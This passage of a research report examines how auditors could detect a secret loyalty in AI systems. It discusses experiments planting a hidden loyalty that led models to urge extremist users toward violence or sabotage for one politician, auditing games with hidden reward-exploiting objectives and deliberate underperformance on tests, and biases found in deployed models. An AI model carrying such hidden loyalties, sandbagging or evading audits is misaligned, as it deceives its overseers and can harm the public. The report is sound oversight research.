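These numbers are right only if the system correctly predicted which decisions would matter. If it predicted only half of them, the tilt among the cases falls to 15 points, and she needs about 174 cases and as many controls. The controls may also include decisions that the system wrongly predicted would matter, which would shrink the difference further. So she should separately test decisions that looked important at the time but turned out not to matter.

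A more serious danger is that a decision may have become consequential because the principal won it. Suppose an impartial system makes 2,000 decisions and decides half of them in his favor. He is unusually ambitious and turns 4% of his wins into large businesses, while his rivals do so with 1% of theirs.

| | Principal won | Principal lost | Share he won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
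| Proved consequential | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Did not | 960 | 990 | 49% |

An auditor who compares the last two rows will find a difference of 31 points, even though the system was impartial. A larger sample would only make her more confident in the wrong conclusion. If she chose her cases from a list of the principal's biggest gains, the pattern would be even stronger, because he would have won all of them.

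She can avoid this by selecting cases by a criterion that does not depend on who won. For example, she could take every contract for a part whose total market later grew tenfold, regardless of who supplied it. The person who selects the cases should also not know the winners. This won't always work, since a business that a losing bidder never built leaves few traces.

She can instead replay the selected cases on the archived model with the names swapped, and leave the original outcomes out of the count. A small error remains, because a harmless quirk of the model is more likely to have helped him in the cases he won. If such quirks typically shift his chances by 10 points in either direction, choosing only cases he won would create an apparent tilt of about 2 points.

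Matching can also hide a real bias. Suppose the system favours the principal by giving his bids higher quality scores. If the auditor matches cases and controls on those scores, she compares decisions in which the system has already helped him equally, and the difference may disappear. She should match only on facts that predate the system's assessment.

Finally, if one suspicious decision prompted the investigation, the investigator should leave it out of the test. This avoids the kind of circular analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against in their experiments.

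## What audits of AI models have found so far

In published audits of AI models, the auditors usually question a model, or place it in invented conversations, and look for signs of a hidden aim. They seldom count its decisions. The study closest to the problem of a hidden beneficiary is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in three models and then tried to find it without looking inside them.

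### A loyalty to one politician

The three models were versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All three were loyal to the same politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like any other assistant.

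In 200 new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty 70% of the time (69.5% for the middle model). They behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations where the condition was absent, and in at least 99% of conversations where the extreme plan would have helped a different politician.

In ordinary conversations, the loyal models hardly differed from their originals. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each next token (a word or part of one) and is zero if they are identical. The divergence between each loyal model and its original was at most 0.0043 nats per token. At that rate, an auditor who had both models would need about 700 tokens of text, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which of them wrote it. This would show only that someone had altered the model.

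The auditor tested each model at five levels of knowledge, using five techniques at each level. She could ask the model directly about its loyalty, or write the beginning of its answer, either openly or in a supposedly private scratchpad, and let it continue. She could also remove the chat format so that the model continued a text, or have it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 completions per model, from ten prompts run three times each.

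| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections in 450 completions, all three models | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, and the situation that activates this one | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and the name of the principal | 21 | 17% |
| 5 | The situation and the name | 52 | 33% |

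The original models, without the loyalty, produced no detections at any level.

Knowing the politician's name helped the auditors much more than knowing the situation. At level 3 they knew what kind of user to imitate but not which politician to support, and the models hardly ever acted for anyone but politician A. A fourth model had a cruder loyalty and also acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, but the auditors still found nothing at levels 1 to 3.

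They also ran 20 audits of each model at each level with Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the model it tests. Up to level 4, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts and saw loyal behaviour in 40% of the audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of those of the middle one. But the original version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

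### What zero detections in 30 tries can hide

A technique that fails 30 times in a row may still work up to 9.5% of the time, because a technique with that success rate would have about a 5% chance of 30 straight failures (0.905³⁰, the exact form of the rule of three). The true limit is higher, since the 30 completions came from only ten prompts. If the three runs of a prompt always gave the same result, the limit would be 26%. All five techniques failed at each of the first three levels, however. If the 150 completions for one model and level were independent, the five techniques' average success rate would be at most about 2%.

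Even a 2% confession rate would be useful to an auditor. A confession is evidence by itself, so she needs only one, and at that rate another 150 completions would give her a 95% chance of getting it. The zeros show that these techniques are weak, but a more persistent auditor might still succeed with them.

The 17% figure understates the results at level 4, for the same reason. An auditor who used all five techniques would have had evidence against all three models, with seven detections from the smallest, five from the middle one and nine from the largest.

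An auditor might not have known which answers to believe, because models under this kind of pressure often describe hidden loyalties they don't have. An AI judge with access to the right answer flagged 106 possible detections, but when Lamerton and Roger checked each one by hand, only 71 were genuine. A real auditor wouldn't have the right answer to check against. But the judge's standard was also strict, because a confession had to give the politician's name, the kind of user who activates the loyalty and what the model then does, so a model that revealed only the name would have passed the audit.

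The Petri audits can detect only large differences. With 20 audits of each of two models, a comparison has 80% power only if their rates differ by about 44 points or more. The smallest loyal model's rate was 30 points lower than its original's, the opposite of the expected direction, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in nine such comparisons. The gap is therefore not evidence that loyalty made the model safer, but it shows why an auditor needs a control. Without the original model for comparison, she could easily have mistaken a 40% rate for proof of loyalty.

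As a further control, the researchers repeated the level-5 audit of the middle model with four other politicians' names in place of A, using the five techniques other than Petri. In 50 completions per name, they got nine detections for A (18%) and two to four for each of the others (4% to 8%). None of the four differences is statistically significant on its own, but the other names together produced between 10 and 14 detections in 200 completions, and chance would put A so far ahead at most about 3% of the time. Petri also distinguished A from the other four on three of its four scores.

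This is decent evidence that the model was loyal to A, but the conversations with other politicians are stronger evidence, because the model never acted for any of them in 100 attempts. An auditor using the audit techniques would need about 110 completions for each name to reliably tell 18% from 6%.

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could in principle test every plausible principal in every plausible situation, but they consider this too expensive. Running 20 Petri audits for each combination of 25 principals and ten situations would take 5,000 long conversations, which a large AI company could probably afford. With 2,000 principals, it would take 400,000 conversations, and 20 audits per combination would still miss moderate differences.

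### Why this was not a test of defensible bias

The planted behaviour was overtly harmful. An auditor who sees a model urge someone to commit violence for a politician knows something is wrong, so her main difficulty is getting the model to do it. A biased choice between two good bids is hard to detect for a different reason, because seeing the model make that choice tells her almost nothing about whether it is biased.

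In another respect, their auditors had a harder task than one who samples decisions, because they had no record of real use and had to recreate the situation themselves. An auditor with a list of large decisions knows that each one is a chance for the bias to appear. Apart from the test with other politicians, none of the techniques compared how a model treated different people in similar cases. The low detection rates therefore don't show that sampling 22 large decisions, or swapping the names in them, would fail.

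The most effective method was to check the training data instead of the model. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. In a data set where one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most concerning were planted. The paper's ICML summary concludes that, besides questioning models, auditors will probably need to examine their internals and monitor their training data. But while a conversation that incites violence is easy to spot, a training example in which the model picks the more experienced of two contractors would look harmless, so the monitor would have to notice a pattern across many such examples.

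### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such game. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. Asking the model directly did not reveal it. In a later game, questioning wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

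In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play the same game as the human teams. It solved the game 13% of the time, partly because it stuck with its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* tested an AI investigator on many more models and behaviours. The investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning and in 58% with the best additional tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For the training method that made models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

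These success rates are generous because the investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. A real auditor would still have to test each guess on new cases to find out which was correct.

Two of the 14 planted behaviours resemble partiality. In one, the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Any single answer of this kind could be defensible, but the behaviour applies to policy discussions in general, whatever the stakes. In the other, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats all other users normally.

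The investigator rarely discovered the second behaviour by ordinary questioning. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The bias was easy to see once the investigator knew which group to compare with the rest. The models probably produced those users because their training had included many like them, so an auditor can't count on such a hint.

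### Biases in systems that people were using

In three cases from 2025, people found unwanted behaviour in a released AI system by looking at one kind of request. None of them shows a secret loyalty, but each shows that finding such behaviour depends heavily on choosing the right stratum.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports both average bias and bias within a chosen group of questions. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 political and cultural topics, with five per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, most of all when the question was strongly liberal.

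OpenAI then applied the same method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the fact that most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in 10,000 answered a charged political question, all of those answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be 0.01%.

The estimate is also hard to check. OpenAI did not say how many responses it sampled. If none of them were biased, it would have needed a sample of about 30,000 to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. OpenAI also left out behaviour that depends on web search, where one of the other problems of 2025 appeared.

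The second case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company gave it 50 programming tasks and varied only who the code was for. With no such detail, 19% of its code had security vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. (CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the difference is 8.2 percentage points.)

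The average rate of vulnerable code, 19%, looked unremarkable next to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model on the same basic tests. If one request in a thousand had come from Tibet, the overall rate would have risen from 19% to about 19.008%.

CrowdStrike found the effect because its researchers chose topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and they acknowledge that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. They tested 121 combinations of customer and place, with 250 responses for each. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet about 3% of the time, or a few times in 120 comparisons. The finding is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, all made the code significantly less secure.

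An AI judge scored the code and agreed with a human on whether it was vulnerable in 91% of 85 cases. That sample is too small to rule out that the judge scored code more harshly when the code mentioned one of these groups.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost never refused. Five requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The increase in insecure code is harder to detect, because ordinary code has vulnerabilities too. Distinguishing a 27.2% rate of vulnerable code from a 19% rate takes about 410 responses in each group. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow the party line may have accidentally given it negative associations with these groups.

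The third case is Grok 4, the xAI model mentioned earlier as a possible case of accidental loyalty. In July 2025, Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine (*Grok*, 2025). Grok searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several other users reproduced the behaviour and that it also occurred with questions about abortion and immigration.

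Nobody measured how often Grok did this across all its conversations. Users discovered it by asking for Grok's opinion on controversial subjects, and a small change in wording could change the response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. Another user who asked the original question reported that Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

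Users could see Grok searching for Musk's opinions because it displayed its searches, so they didn't need statistics to detect the influence. With only the one-word answer, they would have had to compare many answers with Musk's known views. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of its company or Musk. Willison recorded that xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis. A model deliberately made loyal to someone would be unlikely to leave such an obvious trace.

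In all three cases the testers could guess where to look, because the subjects were already politically sensitive. It would be much harder to guess that a system favours one particular road builder.

### Whether present audits would catch a secret loyalty

In the January 2026 Forethought note that proposed contests between attackers and auditors, Davidson also wrote that "today black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty". He added that this could change as models become more capable and better at keeping secrets. He gave no evidence for the claim about today's audits, which was a passing example in a note that Forethought describes as rough.

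Lamerton and Roger's results seem to contradict Davidson, at least when the auditor doesn't know the principal. But Davidson did not say what kind of loyalty he meant. Elsewhere in the note he calls loyalties that only a password activates "very hard for audits to catch", so he may have been thinking of a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time. An auditor would have many more chances to notice something in such a model than in one that acts only for extremist supporters of one politician. An AI company could also run far more than 150 completions and 20 automated conversations. His view may be right for a broad loyalty in a model that hides it badly. The evidence so far is against him for a narrow loyalty to an unknown principal, though it comes from small models and small samples.

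The experiments provide much less evidence about concentrated partiality, because none of them tested whether auditors would choose the right decisions to sample. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model makes only defensible choices and favours a principal only when the stakes are high, although the search for this report was limited and could have missed one. The preference for Russia in *AuditBench* is subtle, but it isn't limited to high-stakes decisions. The loyalty to politician A is narrow but not subtle. The contest that Davidson proposed could be adapted to fill this gap.
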